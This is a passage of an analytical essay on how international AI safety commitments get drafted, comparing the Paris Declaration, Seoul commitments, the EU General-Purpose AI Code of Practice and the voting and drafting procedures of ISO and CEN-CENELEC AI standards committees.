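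The judge of compliance corresponds more closely to the people the parties owe the duty to. If the aim is to give customers confidence, an auditor hired by the company may be enough, as it is for company accounts. The White House signatories set up no common auditor and chose no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), and President Trump said the companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A judge the company can dismiss is much less satisfactory if the aim is human control over AI, and the leaders behind the Call suggested an institution of states. Five texts are too few to establish a pattern, though, and an American president who rejects "globalist" regulation would not have proposed a world body whatever his reasons for wanting safety.

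### The Call and the Paris Declaration

The two autumn texts allow a better comparison, because five governments backed both within seven weeks. The main reason given for safety changed from human control and international law in September to safe adoption in November. The November text also had softer wording on outside evaluation and left out the proposed institution. The comparison suggests, but does not establish, that a coalition that argues from adoption will demand less.

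Tallberg and colleagues expect power, interests, ideas and non-state actors all to help explain how AI governance develops. Framing falls under ideas, so it must be weighed against the other three factors, and it explains the individual clauses rather poorly.

The argument that safety helps adoption should have produced a firmer promise on outside evaluation, because a hospital or bank that is nervous about AI will trust an outsider's test more than the developer's own. The Paris text published by the Government of the Netherlands calls for credible and independent evaluation for this reason, to build trust and widen adoption. The qualifications appear later, in the paragraph where the developers list their own duties. This placement suggests that the softer wording had more to do with who had to carry out the promise than with why the coalition wanted it.

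The shutdown clause also fits the framing poorly. A mechanism for stopping a model during training is a way to keep control of it, yet developers promised one in the text about adoption, and the Call doesn't demand one. Developers can build and operate that mechanism themselves, whereas an outside evaluator might find something they would prefer to keep quiet. So a company's preferences could explain why the shutdown clause is firm and the clause on outside evaluation is soft.

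President Macron's small group of governments and companies probably didn't call for an institution because it could hardly found a UN body on its own. Finland and Norway addressed their request for one to UN member states. The group did ask whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with incidents, which may be as close as it could get to proposing an institution.

The five governments that signed both texts are the best evidence against a strong role for framing. They are unlikely to have stopped believing in human control between September and November. The Paris signatories cited the Call as part of the groundwork for their own text and described protecting citizens as a collective responsibility. More likely, the governments accepted the language that suited those present. A month later at Dumfries House, several developers were content to be associated with principles about human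 responsibility that assigned no tasks, so they don't seem to object to the language of duty itself.

Framing does matter in one clause, on liability law. The Paris governments promised to clarify that law both to protect those affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. A legislator could satisfy the companies by capping damages at a low, predictable sum, but that would be a poor answer to someone who thinks victims have a right to full compensation. Even if the stated reasons had little influence on the promise itself, later negotiators can cite them when arguing about what would count as keeping it.

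The choice of argument may also affect how long a promise lasts. A company that runs safety tests to win customers has less reason to continue once customers stop asking for them. If it has publicly accepted a duty to test, it can still stop, but it will have to explain why the duty no longer applies. The evidence for this comes mainly from Finnemore and Sikkink's work on landmines and Schimmelfennig's European case. The AI texts of 2026 are too recent to test it.

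### New names for the institutes

The British government declined to sign the Paris statement on 11 February 2025, partly because the text dealt too little with national security. Three days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. But the government also announced a team to study criminal misuse. It said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or free speech.

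Kyle was right about most of the work. The Bletchley signatories said in 2023 that they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, so both subjects predate the new name. The institute continued to test models and kept its roles in the International AI Safety Report and the network's joint exercises. The new name narrowed the institute's public purpose more than it changed its testing. Bias was also among the concerns listed at Bletchley, but campaigners on bias can no longer point to a broad promise of "safety" in the institute's name.

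Governments treat security as both a duty and an interest, so the change from "safety" to "security" is not simply a move from duty to interest. But "security" appeals to a different audience. Defence and interior ministries know how to work with a security body, and so does an American administration that dislikes talk of AI safety.

The international network's change of name went further, since "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" describes what its members do but not why. The old name, International Network of AI Safety Institutes, no longer described them, because by then two of the most important members had dropped "safety" from their own titles. One was the United States, which turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

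The network's work seems to have changed before its name did. The third joint exercise, announced in July 2025, focused more on methods than on how safe the models were. A neutral name makes it easier for governments to stay in the network while they disagree about regulation. It also leaves outsiders fewer commitments to hold members to, because an organisation that promises measurement keeps its promise by publishing results, even if nobody acts on them.

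On the day of the Accord, President Trump ordered US officials to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition of the new term within 60 days, according to Business Standard. If Congress turns the Accord into law, the definition could matter more than the name, because it might determine which models the law covers.

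## Does leadership change when a coalition starts drafting?

An appealing reason or a neutral name can bring parties into a coalition, but eventually someone has to write the clauses. Scholars of international agreements have long suspected that different people lead at that point. In the usual version of this idea, the thinkers who led while the problem was getting onto the agenda give way to brokers once the parties start to negotiate.

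### The stage hypothesis

Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, divide the making of an international regime into three stages. During agenda formation, people define an issue and get governments to treat it as a priority. Institutional choice runs from that point to agreement on specific provisions. During operationalization, governments put the agreement into practice. They hypothesize that intellectual leadership is particularly prominent in agenda formation, while entrepreneurial leadership matters more in institutional choice.

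This is a claim about emphasis, so one broker who was active early on doesn't refute it. Levy and colleagues don't assign structural leadership to any stage, but they suggest that threats work badly during operationalization. On problems such as cross-border air pollution, powerful states have sometimes achieved more by helping weaker states carry out an agreement than by threatening them.

Young (1998), in *Creating Regimes*, calls the middle stage "negotiation" and argues that each stage has its own political dynamics. He studied two Arctic arrangements, the Arctic Environmental Protection Strategy and the Barents Euro-Arctic Region. Both rest on agreements without legal force and mainly set up programmes of joint work, so they resemble most AI declarations more than the ozone treaty does.

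The stages still fit AI coalitions awkwardly, because the parties often go through them more than once. Governments agree on a short declaration, then someone drafts a longer text to fill in the details, which starts a second negotiation with different people. A broker who led the first negotiation may have no part in the second.

### The climate talks

The history of the climate treaties fits the claim about ideas well. In the 1980s few governments had a firm position on global warming, which left room for individuals to influence the issue. Scientists who met at Villach in Austria in 1985 helped make warming a subject for policy as well as research. But the people who carried the issue between scientific meetings and ministries were organising as well as thinking, so strategic leadership was present from the start, before formal negotiations began.

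Later in that stage, small "green" states joined in, while opponents of strong action began to organise. By the time governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, they were settling much of the agreement through ordinary bargaining between states. Brokers still mattered, and Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, gave delegates his own text and pushed them through a long final night. But he could not have settled the emission targets without the largest economies. The European Union accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%, but the United States never ratified the protocol.

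So the claim about brokers holds only partly for climate talks, where officials brokered effectively but had to work with the states that had the most to gain or lose. This is probably because climate policy sets interests sharply against one another, and a broker can't create overlap between positions that have none. Leadership of every kind was fairly modest in these talks, and its effects often didn't last.

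If the same holds for AI, a broker should have most influence over provisions that are easy to comply with, such as a shared format for test results. A clause that could delay a frontier developer's product would depend more on the developer and its home government. This is an inference from one other field, climate, which may be an unusually hard case.

### Why drafting can move influence

The simplest reason is that somebody has to write the draft. If eight governments each bring a text with ten clauses, they have 80 clauses to compare. The chair can reduce that to ten by proposing one draft, which negotiators call a single negotiating text, and asking the governments what they would change in each clause.

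Whoever writes the draft gains influence over the outcome when amendments require consensus. Suppose three governments are deciding how many days outside evaluators should get with a model before its release. They prefer 10, 20 and 40 days, and each would accept anything in that range over no agreement. If they can amend the draft only by consensus, a draft that says 15 stays at 15, because the first government won't raise it and the other two won't lower it. A draft that says 35 stays at 35 for similar reasons. Under majority voting, either draft would move to 20. A consensus rule therefore protects the parties from a draft they find unacceptable, but it also protects the drafter's choice among the acceptable ones.

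*The Accoucheurs of the Constitutional Treaty* (Kleine, 2005) examines the Convention on the Future of Europe, which the EU's leaders called in December 2001. It brought together more than 200 people, counting alternates. Its steering group, the Praesidium, was supposed to give the work momentum and a starting point, but instead worked towards a single, ambitious text. Nobody had defined "consensus", so the Praesidium also decided what the word meant. The Convention ended with a proposal for a European constitution.

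This is partly because a single text lets each party in a large meeting see what it would get by agreeing, and tabling one can signal that the general debate is over. Kleine adds that other parties will confide in a chair only if they find the chair credible. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik is much more sceptical and thinks such leadership is generally late and redundant, because governments can usually find the deal themselves. Kleine's conference paper does not test these explanations against each other, so the Convention shows that a drafter can become important, but not how much the drafter changed. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, which shows the limits of controlling a text when people outside the negotiations must approve it.

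Writing the definitions gives a drafter another kind of influence, as the dispute over when Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests. A developer that fails to block a requirement to test before release can still weaken it considerably by getting its preferred definition of "release" adopted.

Time and staff also affect who can influence a draft. Written comments on the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice were due by noon on 28 November 2024, about two weeks after its release. The comment period for the third draft ran from 11 to 30 March 2025. A large developer can meet such deadlines by giving each chapter to a different lawyer. A charity with one AI specialist has to choose which clauses to read closely, and those clauses may have moved by the next draft.

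Finally, those who would have to comply can refuse to sign, though how much this helps them depends on what happens if they do. Suppose that following a voluntary code costs a developer 5, while proving in another way that it obeys the law costs 8. The drafters can add demands that cost the developer almost 3 more before it would prefer the other way. If there is no law, the developer loses nothing by refusing except the good publicity and other benefits of signing, so it will sign only if those are worth more than 5. By passing a law, a legislature can therefore let drafters make a code stricter, even if it takes no part in the drafting.

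### From Hiroshima to the OECD

The Hiroshima code passed from a group of governments to an international organisation. Japan led the work as G7 president in 2023, and G7 leaders endorsed a code with eleven actions for developers, including testing by their own staff and by independent outsiders. The leaders didn't specify how much testing was needed or how anyone would know it had happened.

The OECD, whose staff had already supported the G7's work in 2023, took on the job of filling that gap. It tested a questionnaire with developers during Italy's G7 presidency in 2024 and launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Participating companies describe how they carry out the code's actions, and the OECD publishes their answers.

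The OECD's questionnaire gave it influence over what companies disclose, but very little over what they do. The people who write the questions decide what outsiders can compare. If they ask whether and how a company uses external experts, a company that uses none has to admit it or leave an awkward gap. But the OECD doesn't grade the answers, and a company that reports having no outside evaluators has still answered the question.

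Japan continued to lead by recruiting followers while the OECD worked on the detail. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for countries outside the G7 that support the process. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that states remain the decisive actors in setting the agenda, negotiating and implementing non-binding AI commitments, even when companies and other bodies take part. The Hiroshima process fits this argument formally, since the G7 governments gave the OECD its task, but it fits less well on who chose the words. Ministers rarely write the questions in a form, and a poorly worded question can let a company avoid the subject.

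### How experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the best public case because its drafters published three drafts before the final text. Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August, so the drafters had little time left.

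European legislators had left a lot for the drafters of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to decide. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that general-purpose AI entered the AI Act late in the legislative process and that the provisions on it remained rather vague. More than a thousand participants from industry, universities and civil society then spent nine months on the Code. The independent experts who chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts included Yoshua Bengio, who was leading the International AI Safety Report at the same time.

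The participants did not have equal standing. The AI Act gives model providers a leading role in drawing up such codes and other groups a supporting one. Developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. Near the end of the process, critics complained that several leading American companies had privileged access and disproportionate influence over the final text. The drafters needed to hear from developers what was feasible, but meetings held for that purpose also gave developers an opportunity to oppose requirements by arguing that they were infeasible.

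How much did the text change? Three provisions give a mixed answer.

| Provision | Starting point | Later version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | November 2024: "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | July 2025: independent outside evaluation, with two exemptions | Clearer duty, with defined ways out |
| Performance indicators | December 2024: included | March 2025: dropped | Harder for outsiders to check |
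| Risks to fundamental rights | AI Act: part of the definition of systemic risk | March 2025: left out of the main list of selected risks | Weaker |

The demand for outside evaluation is the most revealing because it seems to have come from the drafters. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* notes that the AI Act does not provide for such external audits. The chairs nevertheless asked in their first draft for expert testing by outsiders, such as third-party evaluators and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. techUK (2025), a British trade body, also found the demand for independent external experts in the third draft.

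Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reported that industry bodies called the external risk assessments "burdensome". In the last drafting round, lobbyists asked for these assessments to become optional. Their proposal would have encouraged outside assessment where a model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, and the developer lacked the expertise to assess those risks but could find qualified assessors.

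The drafters kept outside evaluation as a requirement, although the companies had asked for it to be optional. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article on the final text, a signatory can avoid it only by demonstrating that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or by showing that it was unable to appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. These exemptions look a lot like two of the lobbyists' conditions, but that doesn't prove the lobbyists won them. The drafters had good reasons of their own to exempt minor updates and to avoid demanding evaluators who don't exist, and the lobbyists may even have built on wording that the drafters had already considered.

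That is reasonably good evidence of leadership by the drafters. They controlled the text and used it to promote outside evaluation, and developers accepted something many of them had resisted. The AI Act helped considerably, because refusing to sign would not have exempted a developer from the law.

Other changes suit the companies better. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has two commitments on transparency and copyright and 16 on systemic risk, but it drops the previous version's performance indicators. An outsider could check an indicator such as the number of days between a serious incident and the report on it. The drafters said they were streamlining the Code, which is plausible, since companies can also meet indicators by producing paperwork. But a company with something to hide would welcome the change too.

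Civil society groups had more reason to complain about the treatment of rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objects in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters left discrimination and privacy out of their selected risks, although the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights. Its argument from the Act is strong. The drafters may have judged that biological weapons and cyberattacks are easier to trace to a particular model than discrimination is, or they may have given way to pressure from companies, and the change of wording is consistent with either explanation.

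Text in one draft was not guaranteed to stay in the next. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters warned that feedback they had incorporated might not survive into the final text, and that they might not yet have considered passages they had left unchanged. A clause's disappearance between two drafts is therefore weak evidence that its supporters lost, unless there is a record of someone opposing it.

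In a statement that artificialintelligenceact.eu published with the final Code, the safety chapter's drafters mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but they don't explain which provisions they traded away. They also call their own chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. One legal constraint was probably that a code meant to show compliance with a law can't easily demand much more than the law does. Meta made a similar argument when it refused to sign, claiming that the Code went far beyond the Act.

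*Regulating AI Agents* counts 24 signatories, including Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which it could do because the drafters had written the three chapters separately. Splitting the text helped broker agreement, because a company that objected to the copyright rules could still accept the safety ones. It also let xAI choose the part it preferred.

### One clause in three settings

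The Seoul commitments, the EU Code and the Paris Declaration all include a promise of independent evaluation. Comparing this promise across the three shows the effect of drafting more clearly than comparing whole texts, because the basic demand stays the same.

| Text | Qualification | Who decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Outsiders take part "if at all"; external results count "as appropriate" | The developer |
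| EU first draft, November 2024 | Testing must be "sufficient" | The developer, following official guidance "where available" |
| EU final Code, July 2025 | None needed if the model is "similarly safe" or no qualified evaluator is available | The developer must make its case, and the regulator can dispute it |
| Paris, November 2026 | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | Mostly the developer |

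The clause was loose in Seoul, firmer in Brussels and loose again in Paris. The Code went through the longest drafting process of the three and has the strongest clause, so drafting does not always hand influence to the companies. The pattern fits the presence of a law much better. Seoul and Paris had no legislation behind them, so a company could refuse to sign without having to prove anything.

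The qualifications also differ in kind. Drafters use "appropriate" when they haven't agreed, which leaves the disagreement to whoever has to act on the clause. "Similarly safe" is narrower, because a claim that a model is similarly safe can be false. The test depends partly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. If a developer updates a model and the new version scores almost the same as the old one, the developer has a reasonable case for skipping another outside evaluation. The case is weaker if the new version can also run for days on its own with access to a company's network, since the benchmarks may not measure what such a system does. A frontier developer's most capable new model is the least likely to resemble anything already on the market, so if the regulator reads the exemption strictly, it should rarely apply to the most dangerous models.

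The other exemption has a less obvious weakness. A developer that starts looking for an evaluator a week before launch will have trouble finding one, so how strict the clause is in practice depends on how early and how seriously the developer has to look.

The final Code also contains a general principle that runs against these exemptions. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least the state of the art. They can use something less advanced if it conclusively rules out the systemic risk. The default is therefore demanding, and a developer that wants to do less has to justify it. The Paris reference to existing practices sets almost the opposite default.

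The word "appropriate" is weak evidence that the Paris qualifiers came from Seoul. It appears in both texts, and some of the same companies signed both, but diplomats and lawyers use it in almost everything they write. The phrase about existing practices is more distinctive, but the Government of the Netherlands published the finished text, which doesn't show who proposed the phrase. To credit a particular company, a historian would need a dated draft without the phrase, a message from the company asking for it, and a later draft that includes it. Even then, a government might have made the same request in an unrecorded phone call.

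### A new leader or new methods?

People who say that leadership "passes" to someone else during drafting often run together changes that deserve different names.

In the EU, drafting brought in new leaders. Elected politicians and national governments had settled what the AI Act required, and independent experts then decided much of what those requirements would mean in practice, including one demand that the legislators hadn't spelled out. The Commission and the member states still had to assess the Code and could have refused to endorse it, which supports Natorski's view that public authorities make the final decision. But a government that gets a finished text three weeks before the rules apply has less freedom than it would have had at the start, because rejecting the text would leave it without a code at the deadline.

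Bengio's work on the Code shows that the same person can lead in different ways. The International AI Safety Report made no policy recommendations, but as a chair of the Code he helped write what companies should do and had to deal with their objections. His knowledge probably made him a more credible broker. This also complicates the stage hypothesis, which expects people with ideas to lead early and brokers to take over later. In the EU, negotiators needed expert knowledge more as the text moved from demands any minister could make, such as testing a model, to questions few people can answer, such as when two models are similarly safe.

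Environmental agreements have technical clauses too. The difference may be that climate negotiators could usually rely on scientists to define a tonne of carbon dioxide, while the drafters of an AI code had to settle some of the basic measures as they wrote. If that is right, the pattern could change as evaluation methods mature. Experts would then matter less to each new text, and bargaining over strictness would matter more.

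The Paris Declaration shows no visible change of leader. France called the meeting, and its presidency published the result. French officials may have drafted the whole text, or they may have let companies draft the clauses those companies had to carry out. The public record would look the same in both cases, so the lack of a visible change shouldn't count as evidence against the stage hypothesis.

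Even the EU's unusually open process leaves much of this uncertain. The successive drafts show what changed, but the arguments that persuaded the drafters may have come up in a workshop or a private conversation. The most useful documents would be minutes of the meetings with developers and every participant's comments on each draft. Researchers could then check whether the companies' requests succeeded more often than those of civil society groups. They would need to consider that experienced lobbyists ask mainly for what they expect to get, and that the biggest concessions may go unrecorded because the drafters anticipated the objection.

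The argument over the Code's wording also continued after developers signed it. Levy and colleagues expect those who stand to lose from an agreement to try to redefine some of its provisions once governments begin to apply it. Developers can do that without another drafting round, by claiming exemptions and seeing which ones the AI Office accepts. If the AI Office lets a company treat a much more capable model as "similarly safe" to its predecessor, other companies will cite the decision, and the requirement for outside evaluation will weaken.

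## Who leads inside the formal standards bodies?

Developers and the AI Office will have less room to argue about phrases such as "similarly safe" if a technical standard specifies how to measure them. The people who lead its drafting would then help decide what earlier promises mean.

Two committees do most of the formal standards work on AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 belongs to ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, and JTC 21 belongs to their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. Only national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, can vote in either committee, but company employees can join the groups that write the drafts.

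### From proposal to international standard

A company can't submit its own proposal to SC 42. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook ISO and IEC share, a proposal has to come from a national body, a committee or its secretariat, or one of a few other recognised organisations. Participating members, the countries that have undertaken to contribute and vote regularly, then vote on whether to start the work. Two-thirds of those that vote must approve the proposal, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also name experts to work on it.

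Those experts join a working group and write the working draft. National bodies nominate most of them, but formally they act in a personal capacity. A convenor runs the meetings. The proposer usually suggests the project leader, who is responsible for the text and therefore has a drafter's usual advantages.

The national bodies comment on the committee draft. The committee's officers look for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Under that definition, a lone objector can't stop the work, but the officers have to judge which interests are important and whether opposition is sustained.

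National bodies then vote on an enquiry draft for about three months. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reported that ISO registered a draft on logging the activity of AI systems on 17 September 2025 and planned to open the ballot on 18 November, after translation. A shorter final vote normally follows, in which members can only accept or reject the text. The committee can skip the final vote if the enquiry succeeds and no technical changes are needed.

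### How many countries can stop a draft?

To pass the enquiry and any final vote, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those from national bodies that don't participate in the committee, to be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count towards either threshold.

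Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 in favour and 9 against, and nobody else votes. The draft passes the first test with 70% in favour but fails the second because 30% of the votes are negative, though a few changed votes could reverse the result.

| Case | Participating members | Other members | In favour, among participating members | Against, among all votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
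| The basic example | 21 yes, 9 no | None vote | 70% | 30% | Fails |
| Two of the noes give no technical reasons | 21 yes, 7 valid no | None vote | 75% | 25% | Passes |
| Ten other countries support the draft | 21 yes, 9 no | 10 yes | 70% | 22.5% | Passes |
| Many others support it, but active members are split | 18 yes, 12 no | 20 yes | 60% | 24% | Fails |

If 30 participating members vote and no one else does, eight valid negative votes are enough to block a draft. The United States and China have one vote each, so neither can block a draft alone. The 27 EU countries could block almost any draft if they voted together, but they don't always agree.

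The last row shows why there are two tests. Countries that did none of the work can't outvote a large minority of those that did, but they can help a draft pass despite opposition from a smaller minority. A skilled leader would therefore seek support both inside and outside the committee.

### The European route and its legal reward

JTC 21 drafts standards at the European Commission's request. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, which The European Files lists as risk management, data governance, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Working groups write the drafts. National bodies vote on them at an enquiry and normally again in a later formal vote, with larger countries' votes carrying more weight. The Commission then assesses the resulting standard and,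 if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it usable as a harmonised standard.

A company that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so regulators start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For example, a company that sells recruitment software, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, must run a quality management system under Article 17. If it follows the harmonised standard on quality management, a regulator who doubts its compliance has to show what is wrong. Otherwise, the company has to show that its own system complies. The standard is voluntary, but many companies will probably find following it cheaper than proving compliance another way.

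The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21. They can't vote and don't take part in drafting, but they explain the law and point out early which problems could lead the Commission to reject a standard. About a dozen officials also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025.

An official's warning that the Commission would reject a clause could easily matter more than a national vote, because a standard gives no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites it. The warning is structural leadership if the experts accept it as help in meeting the law's aims, and closer to a veto if they don't. The Commission says it can't interfere in a standard's technical substance if the standard meets the legal requirements and followed the proper procedure.

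That limit matters because the work isn't purely technical. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the two private organisations must also make discretionary choices about how high-risk systems should protect fundamental rights. For example, a committee that decides how much bias a recruitment system can show also partly decides how many unfair rejections to tolerate.

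### Who gained the pen in October 2025?

The work soon fell behind schedule. Slides in a Council of the European Union working document projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, although the high-risk rules were then due to apply in August. The slides attributed the delay to technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission repealed its original request in 2025 and issued a new one with a later deadline.

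The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stepped in that autumn. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects outside the Commission's request until it had dealt with the enquiry comments on the standards the Commission wanted. In mid-October they made two more controversial changes, which CEN and CENELEC (2025) called exceptional and temporary:

1. A small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.
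2. A standard that passed its enquiry could go straight to publication without a formal vote. Any comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version.

The first change moved drafting from the working groups to a few people who already knew the texts. This was a sensible way to save time, but it favoured organisations that could afford to send someone to meetings for years. A newcomer from a consumer group could still comment on a finished draft but had less chance to write one.

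The second change affected national bodies. Normally a country that likes most of a draft can vote yes at the enquiry and ask for a clause to be changed before the final text. If its comment is held until the next edition, it must either accept the clause for now or vote against the whole draft. Countries that care about speed will mostly accept the clause, so the people who wrote the enquiry draft gain influence even though they have no extra votes.

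Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025) by the law firm CMS. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) says the opponents included several of the key people involved. According to ETUC's newsletter, the chair of JTC 21 responded with an implementation plan that took the concerns into account. The newsletter doesn't name the objectors, and the committee's own inclusiveness group reviews its contents, so it isn't an independent source on whether the plan satisfied them.

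CEN and CENELEC answered that the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. This is a fair defence against the charge that a few experts could impose a standard, since national bodies could still reject it. But rejecting a text late gives those bodies less influence than helping to write it.

### What was ready by December 2026?

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had completed the whole route. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement of its publication to 19 October 2026, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard to support the AI Act. The standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only. A maker of recruitment software can use it to show that its management system is suitable, but not that it has controlled bias or managed its risks.

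The October measures probably had little effect on the content of EN 18286. A working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting, and the enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. Skipping the formal vote might have saved time after the enquiry ended, but almost nine months still passed before the Commission's announcement.

The harder subjects have taken longer. An undated fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, which already lists EN 18286 as published, counts 18 published standards and 35 in development at JTC 21. Risk management and the first part of the trustworthiness framework are unfinished. The published documents include a standard on the competence of AI ethicists and several technical reports, so the count of 18 overstates how much of the Commission's order the committee has delivered.

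Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) attributes the postponement of the duties for high-risk systems partly to late standards and slow progress in naming national authorities. A standards committee can therefore influence when a law starts to apply by how quickly it works. A company that wanted more time would have a reason to prolong an argument, but nobody has shown that one did, and the Council slides give enough innocent explanations to account for the delay.

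### The advantage of arriving early and united

In the best-known theory of who wins in these bodies, *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that influence goes to countries whose domestic institutions learn about international work early and bring a single position to it. Learning early helps because each clause becomes harder to change as other members adapt to it. Countries also benefit from a single position because ISO and IEC admit one national body per country, so competing domestic groups have to settle their differences before they can act through it.

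They expected European companies to do well because Europe's national standards bodies are organised in a hierarchy that fits the international one. Companies hear about a new project through their national body, which also passes their views back up the hierarchy. The United States has hundreds of private standards organisations that often compete, so an American company might hear about a project late or find its delegation divided.

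Büthe and Mattli tested this with surveys of American and European companies. Their most persuasive evidence is the comparison with accounting, where the United States had one dominant standard-setter, Europe was fragmented, and American interests did better. If European companies had simply been more skilled or more interested in standards, they should have done well in accounting too. The surveys relied partly on companies' own views of their influence, though, and companies can misjudge why they didn't get their way.

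The theory suggests that China should do well in SC 42, because its government can coordinate a national position, and that the American delegation should struggle. The visible facts don't settle this. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, but the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei at the time. Diab could count as evidence of American influence because of the body that nominated him, or of Chinese influence because of his employer.

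A theory about national voices also has trouble accounting for large companies. The United States has no vote in JTC 21, but American companies can take part through their European subsidiaries. In February 2024 the committee held a plenary meeting at Microsoft's office in Dublin, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether this was a conflict of interest. The European Commission (2025) replied that the Irish standards body had chosen the venue and that a university had hosted the next meeting. Hosting a meeting is poor evidence of control over a text, but it does show that an American company can be well placed in a committee where its home country has no seat.

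SC 42 can also influence JTC 21, which can adopt its standards. This keeps European and international rules similar and saves work. The logging standard, for instance, is on JTC 21's programme, but ISO leads the project, so American and Chinese national bodies can help write a text that European companies may later use to comply with the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory questioned this reliance on ISO, although European bodies vote there too, in larger numbers than anyone else.

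### Who sits on the committees?

Corporate Europe Observatory published the most widely cited count in January 2025. It found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted worked for companies or consultancies, and on this basis argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

The number is useful but uncertain because it may leave out many of the committee's experts. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports more than 300 experts at the committee's plenary four months later. If the 143 are a subset of about 300, some 79 people are known to be from companies or consultancies, and the affiliations of the 157 outside the subset are unknown. The business share could then be anywhere from 26%, if none of those 157 worked for business, to 79%, if all of them did. These extremes are unlikely, and the committee may have grown between the two counts.

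Outsiders cannot easily improve on the count. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in August 2025 that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Consultants are especially hard to classify because a consultant may represent a large developer, a hospital or no client at all. Corporate Europe Observatory has therefore asked that consultants declare their clients and that the committee publish its minutes and working documents.

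A headcount is also a poor measure of who influences a text. A company might send ten people who rarely speak, while one editor from a university writes half the clauses. A better study would record who convened each group, who edited each draft and whose comments the group accepted. Those records would also help test claims that the United States or China dominates SC 42. ISO publishes which countries take part in the committee but not the names and employers of everyone in its working groups, so such claims rest mostly on the positions people hold.

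Trade unions, consumer groups, small businesses and environmental groups are represented by recognised organisations that can join JTC 21's work but cannot vote. These organisations have tried to lead by offering expertise. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, produced a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights. Editors can use the checklist without conceding anything to ANEC, so they are more likely to use it, but ANEC's influence is hard to trace as a result.

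Funding would help these groups keep participating. *Governing AI* (Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, 2022) cites *The New Global Rulers* as one source of optimism that modest public funding could sustain public participation, but adds that more recent research finds participation harder to sustain on complex, fast-changing subjects, even with some funding. The drafting groups of October 2025 support the more cautious view, since a grant that pays for attendance may not give its recipient enough experience to count as "already active".

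Pressure for openness has continued. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to secure more transparency from the organisations developing EU standards for AI (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act. But the EU's highest court held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, which makes it harder to defend secrecy about who writes them.

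### Work on frontier models happens elsewhere

Most of these standards cover how an organisation manages AI or controls a high-risk use. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known example, sets requirements for an AI management system. An auditor can certify that a developer assigns responsibilities, reviews its risks and corrects its mistakes. The certificate doesn't show that a particular model is safe, and the standard sets no level of biological or cyber capability at which a developer must stop.

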